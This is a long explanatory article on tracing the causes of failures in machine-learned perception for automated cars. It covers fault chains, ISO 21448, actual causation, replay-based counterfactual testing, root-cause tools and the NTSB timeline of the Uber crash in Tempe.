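# Finding the causes of machine learning failures: causal analysis of single cases and indirect measurement

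## Learned components, their failures and two ways to find the cause

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The most familiar one in an automated car is the detector, usually a deep neural network, which finds people, vehicles and other objects in camera images. When a detector misses a pedestrian, engineers can study that single event and trace it back to the conditions that caused it, or they can measure properties of the data and the network that they suspect cause such misses in general. Both approaches are most developed in work on automated driving, which is also the source of most of their terms.

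### What a detector learns and what it outputs

The network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps that use millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, people draw a labelled box around every object of interest in a large set of images. The training program runs an image through the network and calculates the loss, a single number that measures how much the network's boxes differ from the annotators' boxes. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the whole image set many times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. For a new image, the detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a position and size, a class label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A later step discards the boxes with low scores. A missed person can therefore mean that the network produced no box for that person,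 or that the box was discarded because its score was too low.

A component failure is an output that breaks a stated requirement, so whether a missed detection counts as a failure depends on the requirement. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a requirement that is too vague. A usable one would state what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the detector must still find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it acts unsafely. Under such a requirement, a single missed frame may be acceptable.

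The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. A test set contains 10,000 annotated people, 9,000 on foot and 1,000 on bicycles, all within the operational design domain (ODD), which is the written description of the conditions in which the system has to work, such as road types, weather and light. The detector must draw one box for every person. It misses 270 of the people on foot (3%) and 130 of the cyclists (13%), for a total of 400 misses (4%). Cyclists make up a tenth of the people but almost a third of the misses. One of the 130 missed cyclists appears at dusk.

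### From cause to system failure

Much of safety analysis relies on three terms that *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines for computing systems of every kind. A failure happens when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error, so identifying a fault is a judgment that can be wrong. A fault can lie dormant for a long time until the right kind of input activates it and produces an error. Many errors never cause a failure, because a redundant part masks them or nothing uses the bad value. The chain from fault to error to failure repeats at each level of a design, since the failure of a component acts as a fault in the system that contains it.

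Burton adapted this chain to trained networks. It starts with causes such as gaps in the training data or an architecture that cannot represent the task. These leave the trained model with a lasting weakness, called an insufficiency. It stays hidden until an input with certain features, called the triggering condition, makes the network give a wrong output. Post-processing may still catch the error, for example by comparing the camera's detections with radar data or checking whether objects move at plausible speeds from frame to frame. If it doesn't, the system may act unsafely.

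One possible explanation for the case of the cyclist at dusk is that the training images contained few cyclists in poor light (cause), so the network recognises cyclists badly when contrast is low (insufficiency). Dusk lowers the contrast (triggering condition), and the network draws no box around the cyclist (component failure). The radar does not make up for the missing box, and the car fails to brake (system failure). Every link in this chain is a hypothesis. Perhaps the training set held plenty of cyclists at dusk, and the network missed this one because a parked van hid the front wheel. Or perhaps the radar made up for the missing box and the car braked, in which case the chain stopped at the component failure and nobody outside the company would have noticed.

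Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, list five kinds of weakness that can form the middle link of the chain. Lack of generalisation shows when inputs differ from the training data, as when a network trained on European cities has to work in Asian ones. Lack of robustness shows when something disturbs the input, such as dirt or a squashed insect on the lens. Lack of plausibility covers physically impossible outputs and misplaced confidence, and lack of efficiency covers networks too slow or too large for the car's hardware. The fifth, lack of explainability, fits the chain less well, because no input triggers it and its main effect is to make the other four harder to identify. Sämann and colleagues also warn that insufficiencies are hard to measure, because they become visible only on the particular data that trigger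 them.

### Why there is no faulty line to find

A programmer who debugs ordinary software reproduces the failure, follows the execution step by step and, with luck, finds a line of code that does something its author did not intend. Changing that line removes the failure. The faulty line exists, but finding it can be slow. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large and complex software are elusive because rare and intricate combinations of circumstances activate them.

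A neural network has no such line. The code that runs it performs generic multiplications and additions, and it can be correct even when the detector misses a cyclist. The weights determine the output, but nobody wrote them or can say which requirement any one of them serves. There is also no detailed specification to check them against; Burton observes that training data take its place. He therefore finds the established methods of software safety, which look for errors such as division by zero, poorly suited to weaknesses in a trained model. These methods are still useful for the programs that train and run the network, where ordinary bugs do occur. For example, a routine may swap two colour channels before the image reaches the detector. An investigator should rule out such bugs before blaming the training.

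Repairing a network also differs from repairing ordinary code. To make the network detect the cyclist, an engineer will usually retrain it on different data, which can change all the weights at once and break detections that used to work. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) therefore calls for a demonstration that an update which improves one property does not unacceptably degrade others. A programmer who corrects one line also reruns the old tests, but can usually tell which parts of the program the line affects.

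### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

The same difficulty arose in safety standards for cars. The ISO 26262 series, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, including random hardware failures and systematic faults in hardware or software. It is based on the assumption that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. That assumption fails for a car that has to perceive its surroundings, because the car can hit someone even when every part works as designed.

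In January 2019, ISO published a provisional specification for this kind of harm, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It covered machine learning only in driver assistance that a human driver monitors, a limit that Sämann and colleagues complained about at the time. ISO published the full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022 and widened the scope to all levels of driving automation.

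Risk can come from functional insufficiencies even when nothing is faulty. Some are in the specification. For example, if it omits an uncommon road sign, the system cannot handle that sign. Others are limits of performance, such as the range of a sensor. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system on a motorway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Nothing has broken, but the system has a weakness in classification, and the circumstances that made the sign look like a vehicle are the triggering condition. The standard also allows for weaknesses that cause harm only in combination, as when the camera misses a cyclist and the radar misses the same cyclist for a different reason.

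ISO acknowledges that all these weaknesses could be called systematic faults, but separates them because the countermeasures differ. Correcting a fault restores a system's intended function, whereas addressing an insufficiency may require changing the function itself, improving the sensors or narrowing the ODD. Much of the work under the standard is finding triggering conditions, so that engineers can make the known ones safe and reduce the number of unknown ones.

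These rules are still changing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) has been due for revision since October 2025. A companion document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, came out in December 2024 and applies to cars whose safety-related systems use AI. UL Solutions, a certification company, illustrates its causal model with a training set that lacks one class of animal because the specification didn't require it. When the car encounters such an animal on the road, the animal is the triggering condition and the gap in the specification is the insufficiency.

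### One set of terms

Authors use "error" and "failure" for different links in the chain, so their claims are easy to misread when read together. For Sämann and colleagues, an error is a measurable malfunction of the network, while a failure belongs to the whole vehicle system, such as unnecessary braking. Burton also calls the network's wrong output an error, but for him a failure occurs when post-processing does not compensate for it. In the older terms of Avižienis and colleagues, a missed pedestrian is a failure of the detector and, from the car's perspective, an error inside it. The right-hand column below gives the terms used from here on.

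| Link in the chain | Avižienis and colleagues | Sämann and colleagues | Burton | ISO | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting weakness | dormant fault | insufficiency | insufficiency | functional insufficiency | insufficiency |
| What exposes it | activation pattern | triggering event | triggering condition | triggering condition | triggering condition |
| Wrong output of the learned component | failure of the component, error in the system | error | error | output insufficiency | component failure |
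| Unsafe behaviour of the whole | failure of the system | failure | failure, after post-processing | hazardous behaviour | system failure |

The match is not exact, because ISO ties its terms to the behaviour of the vehicle. Under ISO, a functional insufficiency or triggering condition is only "potential" until someone has shown that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The usage in the last column is looser, since an insufficiency need only produce component failures. Still, it is good practice to mark a suspected cause as potential until someone has established it, and investigators of learned components often fail to do so.

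### Working back from one failure, or measuring suspected causes

Causal analysis of a single failure starts with one observed event and works back to the conditions without which it would not have happened. For the cyclist at dusk, engineers would ask whether the box would have appeared with more light and everything else the same. Burton describes such work as deductive safety analysis, in which engineers take a specific failure found during validation, determine its underlying causes and decide what must change so that it does not recur. He adds that the network's opacity limits this analysis.

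The other way is to start with a suspected cause and measure it across the whole component. An indirect metric measures a property of the data, the model or the development process that stands in for a cause of failure, rather than counting failures. Burton's inductive analysis produces such metrics. It resembles failure modes and effects analysis, an established method in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and trace the consequences of each. One entry in his table for a pedestrian detector links missed pedestrians to poor generalisation, caused partly by an incomplete specification. The proposed remedy is a balanced training set, and the metric is how well the data cover a model of the ODD. In the invented example, the share of training images that show cyclists at dusk would be such a metric.

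Developers have to count failures, but a measured failure rate depends on how often each triggering condition appears in the test set, and nobody knows the true frequencies for open traffic. A condition absent from the test set contributes no misses, however dangerous it is. A count also doesn't explain why the misses happen. Indirect metrics avoid these limits but assume a link between the observable properties and the safety requirements, which *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* acknowledges is a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is wrong, the metric can improve while the detector keeps missing the same people.

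The invented numbers show why neither route can replace the other. The detector missed 130 of the 1,000 cyclists, but at its rate for people on foot it would have missed only about 30. Something about bicycles, or about where and when people ride them, presumably accounts for the extra 100. Only analysis of the image of the cyclist at dusk could determine whether that miss is one of the 100 or one of the 30 that would have happened anyway. But even a complete explanation of that image would not show how many of the other 129 misses have the same cause. In Burton's view, practice needs deductive and inductive analysis together.

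The right balance between causal analysis of single cases and indirect measurement depends on who is investigating. An accident investigator has one event to explain, so measurements of the whole component provide at most a lead. A developer wants both, because the explanation of a particular miss suggests what to repair, and metrics can show whether the repair is going in the right direction before another round of training and road tests. A safety assessor judges the developer's safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. That argument is mostly about journeys that no one has made yet, so the assessor must rely on measurements across the whole component. A well-explained failure is still a useful check, because it may reveal a cause that the developer did not think to measure.

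## Gaps between specification, pixels and learned features

An engineer who explains why the detector missed the cyclist at dusk will use words such as "cyclist", "dusk" and "hidden by a van". The network received only an array of pixel values, which it turned into features, the intermediate numbers from which its later layers compute boxes and scores. A cause that is easy to state in words may therefore match nothing recognisable in the pixels or features, and a cause found in the pixels or features can be hard to describe in words. Safety engineers disagree about how much this limits the usual methods of failure analysis, partly because they disagree about what counts as a cause.

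### Words, pixel values and features

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, distinguish two distributions. The ODD distribution describes, in human-readable terms, how often each kind of weather, road and road user occurs. The sensor data distribution describes how often each combination of pixel values occurs in the images from a particular camera. Both distributions changed when electric scooters appeared on the roads, but the sensor data distribution can also change while the world stays the same, for example when a sensor ages or a supplier delivers a different camera.

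A longer ODD description does not close this gap. A description of a junction can include the light, the colour of the clothes and the texture of the road, but the number of combinations becomes practically infinite long before the description specifies individual pixels. Abrecht and colleagues therefore use the ODD description as a guide to where and when to record, and rely on recordings of real traffic for the details it leaves out.

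A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 6.2 million values. A slightly longer exposure changes nearly all of them and leaves every word of the description as it was. Meanwhile, the single word "dusk" covers both a street under bright lamps and an unlit lane. A data team with a quota of cyclists at dusk could fill it entirely on lit streets. A count of labelled conditions would then show no gap, although the training set still contained nothing like the unlit lane. (Whether such counts predict failures is a question for the choice of metrics.)

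Learned features are even further from the words of the specification. Engineers choose the architecture, the loss and the data, but training determines the features, and most of them have no meaning that a person could name. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which a detector labelled a monkey as a person after researchers overlaid a guitar on the picture. Presumably the network had learned to associate guitars with people. Nobody would have listed a guitar in advance as a condition that causes this error. Similarly, the detector in the invented example might depend heavily on a bicycle's front wheel, and engineers would learn this only by inspecting the features or noticing which cyclists it misses.

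A feature-level cause may also be specific to one training run. Abrecht and colleagues point out that two networks can have equally low loss and still have completely different weaknesses. For example, both networks could have been trained on data with too few cyclists at dusk, while only one of them depends on the front wheel.

### The semantic gap

Another gap arises earlier, between what people want from a system and what they write down. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* follows Bergenhem and colleagues (2015) in defining the semantic gap as the gap between intended and specified functionality, which arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are "more diverse than the system's explicit and concrete specification". It has three sources. The environment is complex and unpredictable, the system and its interactions with people and other machines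 are too, and the system takes over decisions from a human who understood their context. A human driver knows without being told that a rule about pedestrians is also meant to protect cyclists. But if the detector's requirement mentions only pedestrians, the data team has no instruction to collect examples of cyclists, even if everyone in the company intended the detector to find them.

The same paper describes "pedestrian" as an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of an image made of pixel values. In complexity science, a behaviour is emergent if nobody can predict it from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Taken strictly, this definition is too strong for images, because a detector can usually classify correctly, from the pixels alone, whether a person is present. "Pedestrian" is emergent in the weaker sense that nobody can list in advance the pixel patterns that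 count as one. Engineers therefore cannot translate a requirement about pedestrians into one about pixels, and can check whether the network meets it only by trying examples.

### How much of fault tree analysis survives

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, argue that these gaps obstruct two standard methods of safety engineering. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and breaks it down through AND and OR gates into base events, such as a broken sensor. If the base events are independent and their probabilities are known, the tree gives the probability of the unwanted event. Common cause analysis looks for single conditions that disable several parts at once, so that their failures are not independent.

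They argue that people analyse weaknesses in terms of meaning, such as lighting and the position of objects, whereas a network learns correlations in the data. People cannot follow how the network's features connect to its outputs, so it is hardly possible to derive a causal relation between the input data and a prediction. This makes finding the causes of failures difficult and sometimes infeasible, which impedes both methods.

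Fault trees do not work inside a neural network. A fault tree needs base events that either happen or do not happen, but a weight has no state that counts as broken, so it has no probability of failure. No arrangement of gates could describe how millions of weights together lowered the score the network gave one cyclist.

Outside the network, much of the method still works, because people designed the rest of the car. The car fails to perceive a cyclist if the camera's detector and the radar both miss that cyclist, which is an ordinary AND gate. The detector's failure can be a single base event with a measured rate. But it is doubtful that the two sensors fail independently. In the invented example, the detector misses 13% of cyclists, or 130 in 1,000. Suppose the radar misses 5%, or 50 in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both sensors would miss the same cyclist six or seven times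 in 1,000. If the detector also misses all 50 cyclists that the radar misses, the true figure is 50 in 1,000. Engineers can discover this by testing both sensors on the same scenes, without understanding the detector's learned features. Common cause analysis therefore remains possible, and a learned component makes it more necessary.

In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) replace the fault tree with a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities at each node. In their example, size and occlusion affect how well one sensor perceives an object, while distance and traffic density affect the other sensor. Dense traffic also hides objects behind one another, so it affects both sensors, a link that their fault tree leaves out. Dense traffic multiplies the rate of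 missed objects by 9.6 compared with light traffic. Dense traffic with heavy occlusion multiplies it by 32 compared with light traffic and no occlusion.

The probabilities are invented, so these results demonstrate the method but are not evidence about real sensors. The link that the fault tree omits is also weak. A calculation from the published tables shows that the two sensors miss the same object only about 6% more often than they would if they were independent. The more informative result is that Gansch and colleagues had to change the gates so that when both sensors miss an object, the combined output misses it in 95% of cases instead of always. They explain that a model of objects in a picture, as opposed to bits and pixels, cannot reproduce fully deterministic propagation and needs some room for error.

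Analysts can also take the tree one step into the detector. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, examined Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, two detectors that were already well established at the time. Both propose many candidate boxes, adjust their position, classify their content and remove duplicates. Miller and colleagues identified five ways in which this sequence loses an object:

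- No candidate box covers the object.
- The adjustment moves a good box off the object.
- The classifier takes the object for another class.
- The classifier takes it for background.
- A more confident but badly placed box displaces the correct one when the detector removes duplicates.

An engineer can tell which of these happened from the boxes and scores at each step, without interpreting any features. Surprisingly, Miller and colleagues found that when a detector's output contains a badly placed box, the classifier is mostly responsible, rather than the part that positions boxes. Detectors with different designs need a different list, and in every case the list locates the failure but doesn't explain why the classifier gave a cyclist a low score.

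Willers and colleagues are therefore right about the inside of a network but too pessimistic about the analysis as a whole. Engineers lose strict gates, the assumption of independence, and base events below the detector's main stages. They can still trace a system failure down to the detector's output and look for shared causes among named conditions. The search is limited to named conditions because experts draw the arrows in the approach of Gansch and colleagues. If the detector reacts badly to a compression artefact that no expert thought of, the diagram has no node for it, and its effect is hidden in the probabilities of the other nodes.

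### What "cause" can mean

Lawyers use the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Most causal analysis of single failures relies on the same test, and it works well unless there is a backup cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the problem with a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and the but-for test wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

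Detectors contain backups of this kind. Suppose the network drew a box around the cyclist with a score of 0.40, and the detector discarded it because the threshold was 0.50. Suppose also that a pedestrian right beside the cyclist had a box scored at 0.90. If the threshold had been lower, the cyclist's box would have passed it, but the detector would then have removed the box as a duplicate of the pedestrian's. The threshold caused the box to be removed, even though lowering it would not have brought the cyclist back.

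Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, handle such cases by describing the situation with variables and with equations that determine each variable from others. They then apply the but-for test under certain contingencies, in which some of the other variables are held at chosen values. The difficulty is to decide which contingencies to allow. Under Halpern's later and simpler definition, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

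1. X and the event both occurred.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the event would not have occurred if X had been different and those variables had kept the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the pedestrian example, duplicate removal never affected the cyclist's box, because the threshold had already removed it. If we lower the threshold and still keep duplicate removal from affecting the box, the box survives. The threshold is therefore an actual cause, and the pedestrian's box is not.

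The result is different if two conditions are present at once and either would have been enough to produce the failure. Suppose low contrast alone would have made the network miss the cyclist, and so would the van in front of the wheel. Removing only one of them then changes nothing. Halpern's definition counts the pair as the cause and each condition as only part of it, whereas the earlier versions count each condition as a cause in its own right. Whichever definition is used, an investigator who changes one condition at a time and sees no effect should change them together before ruling either out.

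These definitions have not settled the philosophical question. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential accounts and adds that dozens of papers have tried to improve on Pearl's. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and thinks the most anyone can show is that it is useful. Still, all three versions count anything that passes the but-for test as a cause, so the dispute affects an investigation only when there are backup causes or several sufficient causes.

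All of this concerns actual causation, the causes of one particular event. General causation concerns kinds of events, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", whereas "smoking caused David's cancer" is a claim about actual causation. Halpern and Pearl use general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, to judge what started a particular fire. Inferring general causation from a single case is harder, as a second invented example from Gansch and colleagues shows.

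In that example, weather affects both the brightness of an object and the performance of the detector. The detector misses 5.5% of objects overall and, by the paper's tables, about 4.8% of bright objects. The rate for bright objects is lower because they are mostly in sunshine, which makes detection easier for other reasons. Making every object bright without changing the weather would raise the overall rate to about 5.9%. In the notation of causal inference, the 4.8% is P(miss | bright) and the 5.9% is P(miss | do(bright)), where "do" marks an intervention. An engineer who relied on the correlation and brightened the images would raise the overall rate to 5.66%, whereas a shift towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

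Brightening could still prevent some individual misses even where it raises the overall miss rate. A brighter exposure might therefore have prevented the miss of the cyclist at dusk, even if the developer should not make all exposures brighter.

### One missed cyclist and five possible remedies

Suppose now that there was no pedestrian beside the cyclist and that the van did not matter. The box scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.50. The training set contained few cyclists at dusk. The labelling guide excluded anyone whose outline annotators could not trace, and training treats unlabelled people as background. The requirement mentioned pedestrians but not cyclists.

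Any one of five changes might have prevented the miss. A brighter exposure might have raised the score above 0.50. A threshold of 0.35 would have kept the box without any change to its score. More cyclists at dusk in the training set might have led the network to score this one higher, and so might a labelling rule that included people with blurred outlines. A requirement that named cyclists might have led the company to collect those images or write that rule.

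If these suppositions are right, all five pass the but-for test, so there is no single cause. The five are also not independent. Naming cyclists in the requirement could only have helped by changing the data, the labels or some later decision, so an investigator who lists the requirement and the training set as separate causes is partly counting the same causal chain twice.

A single failure can have more than one correct explanation, depending on what it is compared with. For example, a detector may miss a cyclist at dusk but find the same cyclist at noon. The training set is the same both times, so the light has to explain the difference. The detector may also find a pedestrian on the same road a second after missing the cyclist. The light is the same for both, so the explanation must involve something specific to cyclists, such as how often they appear in the training images.

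The choice also depends on what the person asking can change. An operator whose cars drive again tonight cannot retrain the network by then but can lower the threshold, though this would cause more false boxes and perhaps needless braking. The data team can change the training set for the next release. A court deciding who was responsible may care most about the requirement, even though changing it now would not help anyone already hit.

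Halpern and Pearl build this dependence into their method. The modeller decides which conditions to treat as background, such as oxygen and dry wood in a forest fire, and a fact can be a cause in one model and not in another. They consider this an advantage, because the argument is then about which model better represents the situation. An engineer who takes the trained weights as given can find causes only in the scene, the camera and the processing after the network, while one who takes the scene as given will find them in the training. Neither is mistaken, but readers can easily mistake a report for a complete explanation if its author does not state what they took as given.

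Some of the five explanations are also easier to test than others. An engineer can lower the threshold while keeping the recorded image, the weights and everything else fixed. Retraining, however, can change every weight, and two runs on identical data may give this cyclist different scores. The claim that more training images of cyclists at dusk would have prevented the miss is therefore a claim about how often retrained networks would detect this cyclist.

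### Candidate causes to carry forward

Sämann and colleagues divide the causes of a network's insufficiencies into inherited and acquired, by analogy with nature and nurture. Inherited causes come from the working principles of current networks. Acquired causes come from the development process: the specification of the ODD and the data, the choice of architecture, the training and the post-processing. They count architecture as acquired because all architectures share the same underlying principles. They accept the inherited causes as given and treat everything that developers can influence as acquired. Their countermeasures act either on the acquired causes or directly on the network's weaknesses.

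The list below combines this split with causes that Willers, Abrecht and their colleagues describe. It also includes scene conditions and ordinary faults, which could explain the miss even though they are not insufficiencies of the network.

| Candidate cause | How it could apply to the cyclist | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the specification | The requirement names pedestrians only | acquired |
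| Poor coverage of the ODD in the training data | Few images show cyclists on unlit roads | acquired |
| Wrong or missing labels | Annotators skipped riders with blurred outlines | acquired |
| Mismatch between training data and operation | The training images came from a different camera | acquired |
| Choice of architecture or loss | The loss gives a nearby cyclist no more weight than a distant one | acquired |
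| Post-processing | The threshold or the removal of duplicates discarded the box | acquired |
| Reliance on correlations | The network depends on seeing the front wheel | inherited |
| Brittleness | Slight sensor noise lowered the score | inherited, though training can make it better or worse |
| Change in the world since training | The cyclist rode a new type of cargo bike | neither |
| Condition of the scene | Low contrast, or a van in front of the wheel | neither; a triggering condition |
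| Ordinary fault | A routine swapped two colour channels | neither; a fault in software or hardware |

Several rows can apply to the same miss. For example, low contrast may have exposed a weakness caused by poor coverage or missing labels. Darkness would then explain why the detector failed at that moment, but not why it is weak in the dark.

The table omits some of the concerns that Willers and colleagues raise, because these problems hide weaknesses instead of producing them. One is inadequate separation of training and test data, for example when consecutive frames of one recording end up in both sets. This does not lower any cyclist's score, but it makes the measured miss rate lower than the true rate. It can still be a but-for cause of an accident, if a test on properly separated data would have stopped the developer from releasing the detector. Investigators should record it as a cause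 of the release, separately from the causes of the missing box, because cleaner test data would not make the detector better at finding cyclists.

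## Reconstructing a single failure from the recording

Most of the possible causes of a missed cyclist look the same from outside the car. To tell them apart, investigators use the car's recording to reproduce the failure, then change one condition at a time until the failure disappears. Each change is a counterfactual test, and its result depends on how closely the rerun matches the original event.

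### From the log to the smallest change

For the cyclist at dusk, whose box scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.50, the work goes in this order:

1. Secure the logs and the exact version of everything that ran. This includes the weights, the thresholds, the camera's calibration and the raw images, as opposed to compressed video. If the developer has retrained the detector since, the new version's score for this cyclist is weak evidence about the old one.
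2. Check the ground truth, meaning what was really on the road. Perhaps an annotator drew the box around a parked bicycle, or the cyclist was farther away than the distance at which the requirement applies. In either case there is no component failure to explain.
3. Run the recorded images through the same version and see whether the score comes out at 0.40 again. If it comes out at 0.70, something differs between the car and the laboratory, such as a dropped frame or a different image format, and that difference becomes a suspect.
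4. Find the first component that went wrong by comparing each output with the ground truth, from the sensors to the brakes. The first wrong output is not always the most important cause, because a later component may have had the job of catching it.
5. Change one condition of the input and keep the rest fixed. Brighten the image, then restore it and remove the van. If neither change works alone, try both together.
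6. State the smallest change that removed the failure, along with the changes that did not. For example, a tenth more exposure might raise the score to 0.52, while removing the van leaves it at 0.41.

Exposure and distance have no common unit, so the choice of which change counts as smallest is partly subjective. It is safer to report several small changes than to pick one. The result also covers only inputs and outputs. To find out why low contrast lowered this network's score, engineers need other tools, such as heatmaps and attribution to training examples.

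### Replaying the log, editing the image or rebuilding the scene

An investigator needs to control a single condition, observe what every component did and repeat the run with the same result. No single method of rerunning an event is best at all three.

Log replay runs the software again on the recorded sensor data. The images are real, and engineers can save every intermediate output. But the recorded data stays the same when the software acts differently. If a lower threshold makes the software brake, the next image still comes from a car that did not brake, and from then on the replay matches no possible drive. Engineers can therefore use replay to study the detector, but they can use it to study the whole car only up to the first action that differs from the recording.

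Editing the image can change one condition, such as whether the van is present, but the network may react to traces of the edit. Software that removes the van has to fill in the wheel behind it, and the generated wheel may be sharper than a real one would be at dusk. Brightening a dark image also brightens its noise, so it does not reproduce a longer exposure. A useful control is an equally large edit that should not matter, such as replacing a patch of wall beside the cyclist. If this changes the score as much as removing the van did, the first result is not evidence that the van mattered.

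Rebuilding the scene in a simulator gives the most control and lets the car's actions affect what it sees next. But the network then receives computer-generated images, so the first step is to check that it still misses the cyclist in the unchanged scene. If it detects the cyclist there, detecting the cyclist in a changed scene doesn't show that the change mattered. Someone also has to decide how other road users behave once the car acts differently. If they follow their recorded paths, a driver behind may run into the car after it brakes, and if they follow a model of human behaviour, the result depends on that model.

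### Failures that do not come back

Some failures appear in one replay and not in the next. Feng, Ye and colleagues note in *ROCAS* (2024) that two runs with the same set-up can differ because of noise. A box whose score is close to 0.50 will pass the threshold in some runs and not in others, so a single successful rerun after a change is almost no evidence that the change worked.

Suppose the miss appears in 3 of 20 replays before a change and in none of 20 after it. If the change did nothing and three of the 40 runs were going to fail anyway, all three would fall in the first 20 about 12% of the time. Twenty clean runs are also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate as high as 14%. If the miss instead appeared in 9 of 60 runs before the change and in none of 60 after it, chance would produce that split only about once in 700 tries.

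A failure that never recurs should stay on file as unexplained rather than be dismissed as a fluke. More likely, the log is missing something that mattered, such as a message arriving late because the computer was overloaded.

### Tools that search for the cause

Feng and colleagues automated most of the procedure for simulated accidents. In their main example, LAV, an open-source driving system, stops abruptly in a roundabout behind a red truck. A network estimates the probability that the car should brake, and the surrounding code brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1. For this truck the estimate is around 0.2, presumably because the truck resembles a red light.

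Their tool first replays the accident in a simulator and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it, which here is removing the truck. It then compares the messages exchanged by the software's modules in the runs with and without the accident, and looks for the first module whose messages differ by more than the usual noise. Finally, it puts the truck back and searches that module's settings. Raising the braking threshold to 0.20 prevents the stop, but raising the speed limit changes nothing. The car must also drive almost exactly as before until shortly before the accident, because otherwise the search could prevent every accident by leaving the car parked.

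Feng and colleagues tested the tool on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, most of them involving Baidu's driving system Apollo. They counted a result as correct if it matched the setting that earlier research had confirmed. The tool succeeded on ten types. In the other two, no setting could help because the software lacked a necessary feature, such as a way to avoid a collision from the side or rear while stationary. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and limiting the search to one module excluded 86% of them on average. Without this step, the search found nothing in 12 hours.

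These results are less useful for perception than they seem. Perception was responsible in only two of the ten solved types, which cover 7 of the 144 accidents, and both times the tool identified the braking threshold. In one type, the network reacted to a red truck, and the tool could not explain why. In the other, the car obeyed a traffic light meant for a different direction, and the smallest successful change raised the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90. A car with that setting might also drive through red lights it should obey. Feng and colleagues checked for new hazards on 200 slight variations of the original runs, which would probably not reveal this one. They acknowledge that a person still has to interpret each result, and that the tool can help tune settings but not fix them.

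*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) needs less computation because it reruns nothing. The tool cuts a recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and discards stretches with no junction or other road user nearby. This removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of those that mattered. For each risky frame that remains, the tool runs a fixed series of checks. It checks whether the software marked the other vehicle as one to ignore, predicted the wrong path for that vehicle, made a bad decision such as overtaking at a junction, or planned an unsafe speed. It also checks whether the car failed to follow its own plan.

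The tool found at least one cause in 103 of 110 simulated Apollo accidents, and the other seven were minor scratches. It labelled the car "out of control" in all 103, because every accident in the set happened in rain or snow. The label may be accurate each time, but only a rerun on a dry road could show whether the skidding mattered. Sun and colleagues also planted eight faults in Apollo and recorded 1,206 resulting accidents. The tool identified the planted fault in 96% of the accidents caused by prediction faults and 86% of those caused by planning faults. When several causes appeared, it treated the longest-lasting one as the main cause by convention, without a counterfactual test.

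This tool would be little help with the missed cyclist. None of its five causes is a perception error, and it checks predictions against positions the car recorded later, which don't exist for a cyclist the car never detected. The tool also counts a reasonable prediction as wrong if the other driver then swerved without warning.

Both teams tested on driving software from around 2021, so their success rates apply to an older generation of systems. Both tools also require software built from separate modules whose messages they can read. In an end-to-end system, where one network turns sensor data into driving commands, Feng and colleagues' tool could still find the object that triggered the accident, but not the module or setting responsible.

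### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had Uber play back the sensor data. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

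| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
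| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | operator takes the wheel |

The investigators also checked the recordings against other evidence. On the dashboard video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than on the video. They compared Uber's log with data from Volvo's control modules, and the two matched.

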